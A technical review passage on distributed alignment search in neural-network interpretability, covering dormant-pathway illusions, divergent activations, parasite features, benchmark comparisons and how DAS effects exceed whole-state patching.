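The purely illusory direction has a lower loss than the planted one when g² is above 2. More generally, its loss is lower when the size of the disconnected coordinate times the weight on the dormant one is more than twice the same product for the planted coordinate. A mixture of the two directions has a lower loss than either at every value of g above zero, so more training moves the search away from the planted direction. The IIA doesn't detect this, because it is 100% for both the planted direction and the mixture. The mixture also raises the total above 1, the value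 that copying the whole state gives, and this excess is a useful warning sign.

If the planted variable isn't at the site at all, only the illusory direction remains, as at the two-coordinate site and in Makelov and colleagues' account of the MLP. If the task requires an exact number instead of a True-or-False answer, the optimiser has no preference. In the copy network, every direction (w₁, w₂, w₃) of length 1 with

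(w₁ + w₃)(2w₂ + w₃) = 1

produces the right number for all inputs. Both the third neuron and the illusory direction satisfy this equation, and so do infinitely many others.

More varied training pairs help against directions that pick up unrelated quantities, but they don't solve this problem, because the disconnected coordinate depends on the planted variable itself and so agrees with it on every input. Strict IIT doesn't solve it either, because its penalty applies to swaps of whole components, which don't activate the dormant direction. InterpBench models would therefore suit a direct test, in which a researcher could run DAS on an MLP that lies outside the planted circuit but between two parts of it. A high score there would be a false positive.

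The three-coordinate network shows that Makelov and colleagues are right that the search can prefer a pathway the network never uses, and that Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space part isn't a fault in itself. With g = 1, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 copies the planted and disconnected coordinates together and reproduces the source activation exactly, even though half of that direction's squared length is in the disconnected coordinate. The dormant coordinate is the problem. Swapping along the direction with the lowest loss activates it, changing the activation from (−1, −1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), a state that no input produces.

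### Swaps that push a network off its usual states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such states in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce.

Divergence from the natural activations is hard to avoid when swapping coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the swapped axes contain the result of every such swap between their points.

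They also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another. All three methods produced activations that were further from natural activations than a comparison set of natural activations was. This shows that divergence is common, but not that the conclusions drawn from these methods are wrong.

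Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it leaves all later computation unchanged. The simplest case is a change in the next layer's null space. Another is a change from 1 to 3 in a variable when later layers depend only on its sign. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still affect a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about how that layer works.

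Harmful divergence activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so the first two coordinates cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping only the second coordinate produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This is exactly the source's output, although the network normally relies on the last two coordinates. They consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, unless the activations vary in only a few dimensions.

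A swap can also have effects that a test misses. In another of their networks, an intervention meant to change the output from class B to class A succeeds, but through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. The altered network outputs A as intended when a context value is below 0.75, but it outputs C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, which no natural input would produce in that range. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would report a complete success.

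### A loss that keeps swaps close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs whose variables have the values the swap is supposed to produce. The average of these activations, h*, is the target. If h′ is the activation after the swap, the extra term is

½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

which is lowest when the swapped activation equals the target. A weight ε sets how much this term counts relative to the ordinary loss. In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

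They also ran a test with known variables, which is close to a test on a planted network. They generated vectors with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The first meaningful coordinate was near −1 or 1 and the second near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave ten classes. They trained a small network to classify the vectors, then searched for the two coordinates with either the ordinary loss or a version of the new term that applies only to the directions assigned to variables. The search could use any map from a family of invertible linear maps, not just rotations.

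| Loss used in the search | IIA | Earth mover's distance along the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS loss | 0.997 | 0.032 |
| New term only | 0.999 | 0.007 |

The two scores are almost the same, but one distance is more than four times the other. To test whether this matters, Grant and colleagues split eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, then learned a map on one group and tested it on the other. Maps learned with the new term had higher IIA on the held-out group. Across 30 maps, greater divergence during training correlated with lower IIA on the held-out group and accounted for 73% of the variation in it. The maps were trained with three different losses, so other differences between the losses could explain part of this correlation.

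These results show that two searches with nearly equal scores can differ in how well they transfer to new inputs. They don't establish subspace recovery, because the comparison uses IIA and distances, not the angles between the learned directions and the known coordinates. Grant and colleagues warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that their method doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence.

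The full extra term can make a swap more faithful to how the network works while moving the search further from the direction where the variable was planted, as the three-coordinate network shows. With g = 1 and a True source, the target is the natural activation (1, 1, 0). Only a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 reaches it exactly, so a large enough ε would turn the search towards that direction and away from the dormant coordinate, and the swap would then use the network's normal pathway. But that direction is 45 degrees from the planted coordinate, compared with 35 degrees for the ordinary loss.

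## Linear maps that join two unrelated directions

In the dormant-pathway illusion, a swap works through a direction that ordinary inputs barely change. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related error involving a direction the network uses all the time. The search joins this direction to one for an unrelated concept, so the unrelated concept seems to control the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

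### An added neuron for gender

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. An English language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and a direction in one of its layers influences this choice. They then imagine copying the model and adding one neuron to that layer. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.

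Consider a false algorithm in which gender determines the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". A swap along a direction at 45 degrees to both the new neuron and the verb-number direction can make this algorithm look right, even though the model doesn't choose verbs this way and nothing in it uses the neuron's output.

To put numbers on this, suppose the number coordinate is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the verb is plural if the coordinate is above zero. Writing activations as (gender, number), "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5). With the man as the base and the woman as the source:

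1. The source minus the base is (2, 0).
2. The component of this difference along (1, 1)/√2 is √2.
3. The swap adds (1, 1) to the base. The new activation is (0, 0.5), and the verb is "are".

In the other direction, the swap gives (0, −1.5) and the verb is "is". Every swap between the genders matches the false algorithm.

Swaps between two feminine subjects change nothing, so the model continues with "is" where the algorithm predicts "are". If both genders are equally common, IIA over all pairs is 75%, and the model's ordinary accuracy on the false task is 50%. A researcher who tested only pairs that differ in gender would report an IIA of 100%.

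### Discriminative and steering directions

A discriminative direction is a unit vector that separates inputs with some feature from inputs without it. For some threshold δ_disc > 0, every input with the feature has a component along the vector greater than δ_disc, and every other input has a component less than −δ_disc.

A steering direction is a unit vector that controls the network's output, with a threshold δ_steer > 0. Whenever an activation's component along this vector is above δ_steer, the network gives the output the algorithm assigns to "variable true". Whenever the component is below −δ_steer, the network gives the output for "variable false". The definition does not specify the output between these two values.

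An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that is causally independent of it. Sutter and colleagues concede that causal independence is hard to define inside a network, and offer two conditions that they consider generally sufficient but not necessary:

- Data-level independence: the two directions concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number.
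- Subspace-level independence: moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the decision boundary that the steering direction sets.

The added neuron meets both conditions. In a real network, checking the first requires judging what a competent model should do, and checking the second requires an experiment.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Rotations are only one kind of invertible linear map. For any such map, swapping the first coordinate changes the base activation u to

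h′ = u + (r · (v − u)) w

where v is the source activation, r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The swap reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. The product r · w is always 1. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector, so the swap has to read and write along one direction.

A rotation limits how far a swap can move the number coordinate. If two activations agree along the steering direction, an orthogonal projection can move that coordinate by at most half the distance between them, however many coordinates the swap copies. Suppose the added neuron is only −0.2 or 0.2. The man and the woman then differ by 0.4, so no rotation can raise the number coordinate by more than 0.2. The swap at 45 degrees reaches that limit, raising the coordinate from −0.5 to −0.3, and the verb stays singular.

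A more general linear map can amplify the difference. Take the map that turns (gender, number) into two new coordinates:

gender, and number − 2.5 × gender

For the man, these are −0.2 and 0. The swap sets the first to 0.2 and keeps the second at 0, which raises the number coordinate to 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The new activation is (0.2, 0.5), which gives the verb "are". Since r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2.5), the swap reads gender and writes mostly verb number.

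### The conditions for each kind of map

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind of map. For invertible linear maps, they require the two directions not to be parallel, and

(ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc) < ε_gap / ε_spread

where ε_max is the largest size of the steering coordinate on any input, ε_gap is the smallest distance between an input's steering coordinate and a steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. When the two directions are perpendicular, the left side is the amplification that is certain to carry a base across to the other output. The right side is the amplification at which a swap between two inputs of the same class might also cross a threshold. Any factor between them will do.

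In the example, suppose the neuron's size varies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the steering thresholds are ±0.1. The left side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the factor of 2.5 works.

The conditions for rotations are stricter:

δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer

ε_spread + ε′_spread < 2 ε_gap

where ε′_spread is the largest difference between inputs of the same class along the steering direction. The proof uses a direction that mixes the two equally, and a swap along it moves the steering coordinate by half the difference in one coordinate plus half the difference in the other. There is no factor to adjust, so the classes have to be far apart already. A neuron of ±0.2 fails the first condition, since 0.2 is less than 0.6, and one of ±1 meets it. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them gives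 the stated result.)

Both proofs require the network to already give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, but the theorems don't state this condition, and the copied model doesn't meet it for women. Without it, the output after a swap within a class may differ from the algorithm's prediction even though the swap doesn't cross a steering threshold. If a network does give the right answers and all its activations lie beyond the steering thresholds, the steering direction itself separates the two classes, so it is related to the feature. A perfect score from two unrelated directions therefore requires some activations between the thresholds, and an output that stays the same when those activations change within that range. The addition experiment seems to be such a case.

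### Gender and verb number in real models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in unmodified language models. They compared ordinary DAS, which learned a single direction, with a class of maps they call rotation+linear. A map in this class rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap copies only the first of the two resulting coordinates.

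They describe this class as only marginally more expressive than rotations. It adds very few parameters, but for swaps of one coordinate it is as flexible as the full class of invertible linear maps. This is because the vectors r and w always lie in a common plane, and the rotation can map any plane onto the plane of the first two coordinates.

The first experiment used the false rule about gender and verbs in Pythia-1B. The swap took place in the residual stream at the last token of the subject. All subjects were singular. The researchers trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. In some training pairs, both subjects had the same gender, and the map was supposed to leave the output unchanged. The score was the log odds-ratio from CausalGym.

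The richer maps had strong effects in many layers of Pythia, most of all in layer 4. Rotations had weaker but still noticeable effects. The researchers repeated the comparison in two other models. Qwen2-1.5B showed the same pattern, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations did about as well as the richer maps:

| Model | Best layer, rotation | Best layer, rotation+linear | Layers where rotation+linear scored higher |
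|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 | 3 of 24 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 | 26 of 28 |

A score of 2.53 means the swap shifted the odds between the singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 13. A plain rotation produced this shift in GPT-2 Medium, on a rule the model doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may find parasites in this model, or that parasites may emerge with scale, but they leave the question open. The result fits the CausalGym control, in which ordinary DAS connected grammatical distinctions to "dog" and "give".

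The researchers plotted the two coordinates of the map in Pythia's layer 4 as a plane. For each point in the plane, they took a random test sentence, moved its activation there and measured how the probabilities of singular and plural verbs changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated cleanly along one diagonal, while the output changed from singular to plural along the other. As a control, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement in number, where the best layer scored 4.3. In this control, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and the discriminative and steering directions were not at right angles.

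### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number, so Sutter and colleagues chose a second task with a plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. The *MIB* benchmark had proposed an algorithm that adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and raises the tens by one if the ones add up to more than 9. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, only the base has a carry. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

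Rotations do poorly on this variable. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), DAS on Llama 3.1 8B has an IIA of 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. A variant that passes the rotated features through a non-linear function (tanh) did no better, scoring 53% and 65%.

Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the same model at the last token of the input, using 34,400 pairs of sums that the model solves correctly, and tested the maps on 1,000 others. The rotation+linear map worked best in layer 20, where its accuracy was at least 96.6%. From the score alone, the map would appear to have found a variable that rotations had missed.

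The plane for this map resembled the one for gender. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other diagonal. All the original sums lay in a central area where the answer didn't change.

A second check was to delete the learned plane from the activation in layer 20. If the model relied on these two dimensions for the carry, this should cause many errors in sums with a carry. Accuracy was 99.1% without any deletion and 98.8% with it. Deleting random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The learned plane mattered slightly more than a random one, but far too little to be the model's only source for the carry. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that part.

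In the most informative check, the researchers kept the carry as the variable but required a swap to shift the answer by an amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition works this way, because a carry always changes the answer by 10. The richer maps still reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount. Since these maps can link the carry to a shift of 3 as easily as to a shift of 10, their success with 10 is no evidence that the model itself makes that link.

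This doesn't show that Llama computes sums without a carry. The model could represent the carry non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out. It could also have used the carry in an earlier layer, leaving a trace that separates the sums but no longer affects the answer. The carry is a harder case than gender because it is conceptually related to the tens digit, so data-level independence doesn't apply. The claim that the feature is parasitic rests on the geometry of the plane, the deletion test and the arbitrary shifts.

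Another experiment in Llama used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should decide the answer. The researchers trained a rotation+linear map to make the topic decide it instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They trained the map on 600 pairs and tested it on 400 with different nouns and adjectives. In layer 22, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other one by 37. Swaps between two nouns on the same topic also shifted the log odds, by about 1.5 on average, because the training rewarded making the shared label more likely.

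### How parasites differ from dormant pathways

The added neuron resembles the disconnected direction in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case of a parasite feature. They point to two differences. First, the verb-number direction is active whenever the model processes a singular or plural subject, so it isn't dormant. Second, the disconnected direction in the earlier illusion carries the same variable that the swap is supposed to change, whereas a parasite joins two different concepts.

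The discriminative direction can also lie outside the null space and represent something real that the network uses for other purposes. Llama might well use the difference between food and entertainment, for example, but not to decide whether "impressive and rewarding" is praise. Removing the null-space part of a direction, as Makelov and colleagues did, can therefore leave a parasite intact.

Looking for unnatural activations may not help either. In the example with the factor of 2.5, the swap turns the activation for "the man" into (0.2, 0.5), which is exactly what the model would produce for "the women". Measuring the distance from natural activations would therefore not reveal the problem. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about the divergent activations that Grant and colleagues studied. Parasites can activate pathways in misleading ways without moving the network far from its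 usual states.

Parasites also differ from the rival algorithms that Méloux and colleagues counted, which all fit the same network equally well. A parasite can mislead even if the search finds only one algorithm and one map, although a method that accepts parasites will usually accept more algorithms too.

### What this means for standard DAS

Most of the alarming results come from maps that standard DAS doesn't use. Rotations failed to align the carry with Llama, and the experiment with arbitrary shifts used only rotation+linear maps. At least part of the gap arises because a linear map can amplify a small difference between inputs into a large change in the output, while a rotation can't lengthen the difference. This is a reason to keep the restriction to rotations, or to require more evidence when it is dropped. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls on expressive maps, to check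 that the concept is in the model and wasn't learned by the map.

A real variable may need a richer map than this restriction allows. Grant and colleagues have already used general invertible linear maps, including in their test with two known coordinates. When the variable is known to be there, a high score from such a map isn't necessarily suspect, but it doesn't show that the map reads and writes along the right directions. A quick check is to measure the angle between r and w, which is zero in a rotation and 68 degrees in the example with the factor of 2.5. A large angle identifies maps that need the deletion test or a wrong algorithm as a control. It doesn't prove that a feature is parasitic, because correlated variables can also require different reading and writing directions.

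Rotations can also produce a perfect match under the conditions in the second theorem, and the score in GPT-2 Medium shows that they can at least shift the odds on a false rule. That score is weaker evidence than a high IIA would be, because it doesn't measure how often the preferred verb changed. All the subjects were also singular, so some of the effect may have come from making an already likely singular verb even more likely.

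The added neuron could be used in a direct test, which Sutter and colleagues didn't run. A researcher could take a network with a planted variable, add a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use, and search for a false algorithm in which the neuron's feature controls the output. The researcher could vary the size of the neuron's activation without changing the network's behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, a rotation can turn "is" into "are" only if the neuron's values are greater than 0.5 in magnitude, while a general linear map can do so at any magnitude above zero. Running the search over a range of sizes would show how far apart two classes must be before standard DAS reports a variable that the network doesn't use.

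## Scores in pretrained language models and the whole-state comparison

Nobody has planted variables in the pretrained language models that researchers most want to understand, so DAS can't be checked against a known answer there. Benchmark designers instead propose an algorithm as the assumed answer, use it to predict how swaps should change the output, and rank methods by how well the network's output matches the predictions. A high rank shows that a method steers the output well, but not that the network has the proposed variable.

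### Benchmarks with an assumed variable

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues ranked seven methods by their effect on the log odds. On Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66, the difference between the average activations of the two classes 3.17, and a random direction 0.03.

*RAVEL* (2024) added the requirement that swapping one fact should leave others unchanged. A model's activations for "Paris" carry the city's country, continent and language together, and swapping the language shouldn't change the continent. Multi-task DAS, a version of DAS trained both to change the target fact and to preserve the others, did best among the methods tested on Llama2-7B.

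*MIB*, the source of the carry algorithm in the previous section, includes a track for locating causal variables. Its tasks are two sets of multiple-choice questions (MCQA and ARC), two-digit addition, RAVEL's facts about cities and the indirect object task. The indirect object task uses GPT-2 Small. The other tasks use Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and MCQA also uses Qwen-2.5. Only questions the model answers correctly count.

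For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. Suppose the labels are K, R, T and W in the base and F, M, P and Z in the source, and the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source. Swapping in the source's position should give W, the fourth label in the base, while swapping in the source's answer label should give Z. A method that confuses the two variables therefore fails on at least one of them.

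The main competitor to DAS is desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns which coordinates to swap but doesn't learn new directions. It can choose among neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline copies the full activation vector. These are some of the scores, as the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer. The first number is the average over layers and the number in brackets is the best layer:

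| Variable and model | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, principal components | DBM, sparse autoencoder | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, MCQA, Llama | 90 (99) | 85 (98) | 49 (60) | 74 (99) | 74 (100) |
| Position, MCQA, Llama | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 65 (76) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Position, ARC, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry, Llama | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
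| Carry, Gemma | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
| Continent, Gemma | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Language, Llama | 60 (66) | 57 (59) | 49 (53) | 48 (53) | 48 (58) |

DAS usually comes first, and *MIB* points out that this is unsurprising, because no other method in the comparison learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. But for the carry in Gemma, DAS scores slightly below all three versions of DBM, although *MIB* treats all the scores on that variable as chance. In the indirect object task, where the score is a squared error and lower is better, DAS scores 1.93 for the position of the repeated name and 2.19 for its identity, compared with 2.00 and 2.18 for DBM with principal components. Sparse autoencoders generally do no better than plain neurons.

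*MIB* suggests that the carry scores may be weak because the models have no carry variable or because they represent it non-linearly. A benchmark without a planted variable cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*MIB* includes one model with a known circuit, from InterpBench, but only in its track for circuit-finding methods. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, ranked first on the indirect object task in GPT-2 but not on the InterpBench model. The track for causal variables has no such model, so DAS's scores there measure control over the output rather than recovery of a known variable.

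### Copying the whole state as a reference

The full-vector baseline also serves as the reference for every learned swap in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Tanyel and Ayvaz call it whole-state patching. It runs the network on the base input, replaces the entire activation at a site with its value on the source input, and lets the network continue. Because nothing is learned, the effect shows what the network itself passes on from that site.

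Effects are measured by the change in z, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the whole base input with the source input changes z by T, the total effect. Patching the whole state at one site changes z by G, which depends on the site. At the last state before the output, called the readout, G equals T exactly, because everything after that point depends only on that state. At a single position in an earlier layer, G is usually less than T, because the output also depends on other positions.

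In published results, patching part of a state often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, although one might expect the whole to set the upper limit. In CausalGym, DAS swaps a single direction and typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

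Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of movement in each coordinate. For small changes, a swap that projects Δ onto a subspace with the matrix P changes z by

w · PΔ

Now split the activation space into two subspaces at right angles, with projections P₁ and P₂. Together they reproduce the whole difference, so P₁Δ + P₂Δ = Δ and

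w · P₁Δ + w · P₂Δ = w · Δ

The right side is the effect of whole-state patching. The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, whichever method chose the parts. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes z in the opposite direction. For example, if the whole changes z by 3 and one part changes it by 5, the rest must change it by −2. The result is approximate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between the original and patched states.

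Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with two coordinates. The inputs differ only in the first, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates, so w = (1, 1). A direction at an angle φ to the first coordinate has the effect

cos φ (cos φ + sin φ)

which is largest at 22.5 degrees, halfway between Δ and w:

| Part copied from the source | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
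|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The first coordinate is the variable's true direction, and its effect is exactly 1. The direction at 22.5 degrees is less accurate but has a larger effect, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the inputs never change. The remaining direction moves the second coordinate back by the same amount, so its negative effect does not come from a second mechanism in the network.

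For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction is

½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|)

which exceeds the whole-state effect unless w and Δ point the same way. This is why the best direction in the earlier network with planted, disconnected and dormant coordinates moved the output further than copying the whole state. If w is at right angles to Δ, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still does. That is the geometry of the dormant-pathway illusion.

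When all pairs of inputs share one output direction, the angle θ between that direction and the average change in activation determines how large the excess can be. The best single direction exceeds the whole state by a factor of

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the factor is 1.207, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout, which gives a factor of about 3.3. At that angle, most of the difference between two inputs lies along directions that the last step doesn't read.

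### Changing only the objective

The geometry limits how large an effect a direction can have, but the search chooses among directions using its training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which is zero only if the altered run gives the source's answer a probability of 1. If the unaltered network gives that answer a probability of 0.7, a swap that raises it to 0.9 still lowers the loss.

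Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with objectives that have a target. One is the squared difference between the swap's effect and T, computed for each pair. Another comes from CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS keeps the swap used in DAS but trains it to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the swapped run's full next-token distribution and the source run's. In the example above, a swap that raised the probability to 0.9 would overshoot. Bao and colleagues argue that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting.

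The comparison covers 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks from six published sources, including all of CausalGym. After removing combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, 1,168 combinations of task and model remained. For each one, the researchers trained a single direction at the readout from the same three random starts with each objective:

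| Objective | Effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
| CDAS | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. The data, network and starting directions were the same in each comparison, so the objective caused the difference.

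The inputs may also differ in something that counteracts the change in output, in which case DAS could do well by leaving that difference out. For example, in CausalGym's agreement tasks, the base may contain "minister" and the source "senators", which differ in more than number. The researchers built new pairs that changed only the noun's number. The excess remained, with per-model medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing the noun but not its number had no effect on average.

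Larger subspaces didn't remove the excess either. The researchers tried sizes from 2 to 64 dimensions, and almost every case that was above T with one direction stayed above it. In an indirect object task with 20 possible names, no single direction could exceed T, but DAS exceeded it in every model with subspaces of 16 or more dimensions. Within a model family, larger models tended to have a larger excess.

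DAS trained with cross-entropy doesn't always find the direction with the largest effect. In one set of tasks, the base's answer is "ever", to which the models give a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering that probability further would greatly increase the log odds but hardly affect the loss. These tasks account for most of the cases in which some direction could exceed T but the one DAS found did not.

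The approximation was good at the readout. In every model except Gemma-2-9B, the estimated whole-state effect differed from the measured one by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%. Gemma-2-9B passes its final scores through a function that limits their size.

### Sites inside the network

At most sites inside a network, nobody knows the whole-state effect in advance, so it has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six smaller models, for each part of the sentence in every second layer. DAS with cross-entropy scored significantly above G at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that a change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

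Some sites may matter only in combination with another, so copying one alone would understate its role. The researchers also measured how much a site adds when one other part of the sentence in the same layer is copied too, and used the larger of the two effects as the reference. This stronger reference changed the results little, and DAS was still significantly above it at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS showed a significant positive effect where the network showed none by this measure, though most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

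One of their examples is a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which the model should go on to call "great". The source is a negative review, whose answer is "terrible". The table gives effects as multiples of T, with the stronger reference for the whole state:

| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
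| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS has about the same effect as the whole state at "sweet", but more than eight times the whole state's effect at "cherished". A map of DAS scores alone would make "cherished" in layer 10 look like the more important site.

Changes in attention account for much of the difference, as the last column shows. Attention weights determine how much one position takes from another. Tanyel and Ayvaz froze them at their values from the unaltered base run and repeated the swaps. At "cherished", the DAS effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09, so most of it came from making later positions attend to the word differently. At the readout, no attention follows the swap, and the excess comes from the geometry described above. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's total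 excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

A target of T can be too high at these sites, because a site may carry only a small part of the total effect. With the squared error aimed at T, the learned effect exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, only slightly less than the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. CDAS has a similar weakness, since its target is also the source run's output. Of the 4,630 sites where the network showed no significant positive effect, CDAS produced an effect beyond the reference at 3,720 and ordinary DAS at 4,300. Aiming the squared error at each site's own G instead kept the learned effects close to G.

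An objective that targets G removes the excess by design, so a direction can produce the right effect and still be wrong. At the readout, when all pairs change the activation along one line, swapping along either that line or the output direction reproduces the whole-state effect to first order, even though the two directions can be 80 degrees apart.

### CausalGym's ranking reconsidered

CausalGym had already reported whole-state patching, under the name "vanilla", but only as one result among others. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every other score by the whole-state score. For each published model size, the median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1. DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. Probes, differences of means, principal components and k-means clustering exceeded it in only 92 of 1,044 comparisons in total.

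They also found an error in the released code, which passed the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected it, the scores of probes and differences of means rose close to the whole-state score on those tasks, so the published ranking had understated both methods. Retrained DAS still came first on all 19 tasks in each of the five model sizes they reran.

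DAS's lead over whole-state patching did not come from finding better sites. When the two methods were compared at the sites where DAS did best in each layer, DAS's excess accounted for the entire gap between their overall scores. On selectivity, which subtracts the score on arbitrary answers, DAS had no advantage over whole-state patching on the median task at any model size above 31 million parameters.

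In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues traced how information about negation moves through Pythia-1B. Whole-state patching shows the same path, so this conclusion does not depend on the size of the effects. The paper's ranking of methods is less secure, because it favors those that seek large effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined a sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024. It scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B at a site where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. Three new training runs averaged 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published figure is consistent with no excess over whole-state patching.

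### When accuracy hides the excess

IIA depends only on whether the answer changes, so it can miss that DAS shifts the log odds more than whole-state patching does. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer start at −4. If whole-state patching raises them by 5, to 1, and DAS raises them by 12, to 8, both swaps produce the source's answer and count as correct. If whole-state patching raises them by only 3, to −1, it fails while DAS still succeeds, which gives DAS a higher IIA.

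At the readout, DAS's effect exceeded T in 1,103 cases. Its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 of them. In another 317, both methods had perfect accuracy, so accuracy couldn't reflect the excess. Inside the networks, DAS's accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, with medians of 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching.

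In these tasks, an IIA above the whole state's is therefore a warning sign, but equal scores don't rule out a problem. Equal scores are even less informative in planted networks, because successful planting pushes IIA towards 100%. A test on such a network should also record the log odds.

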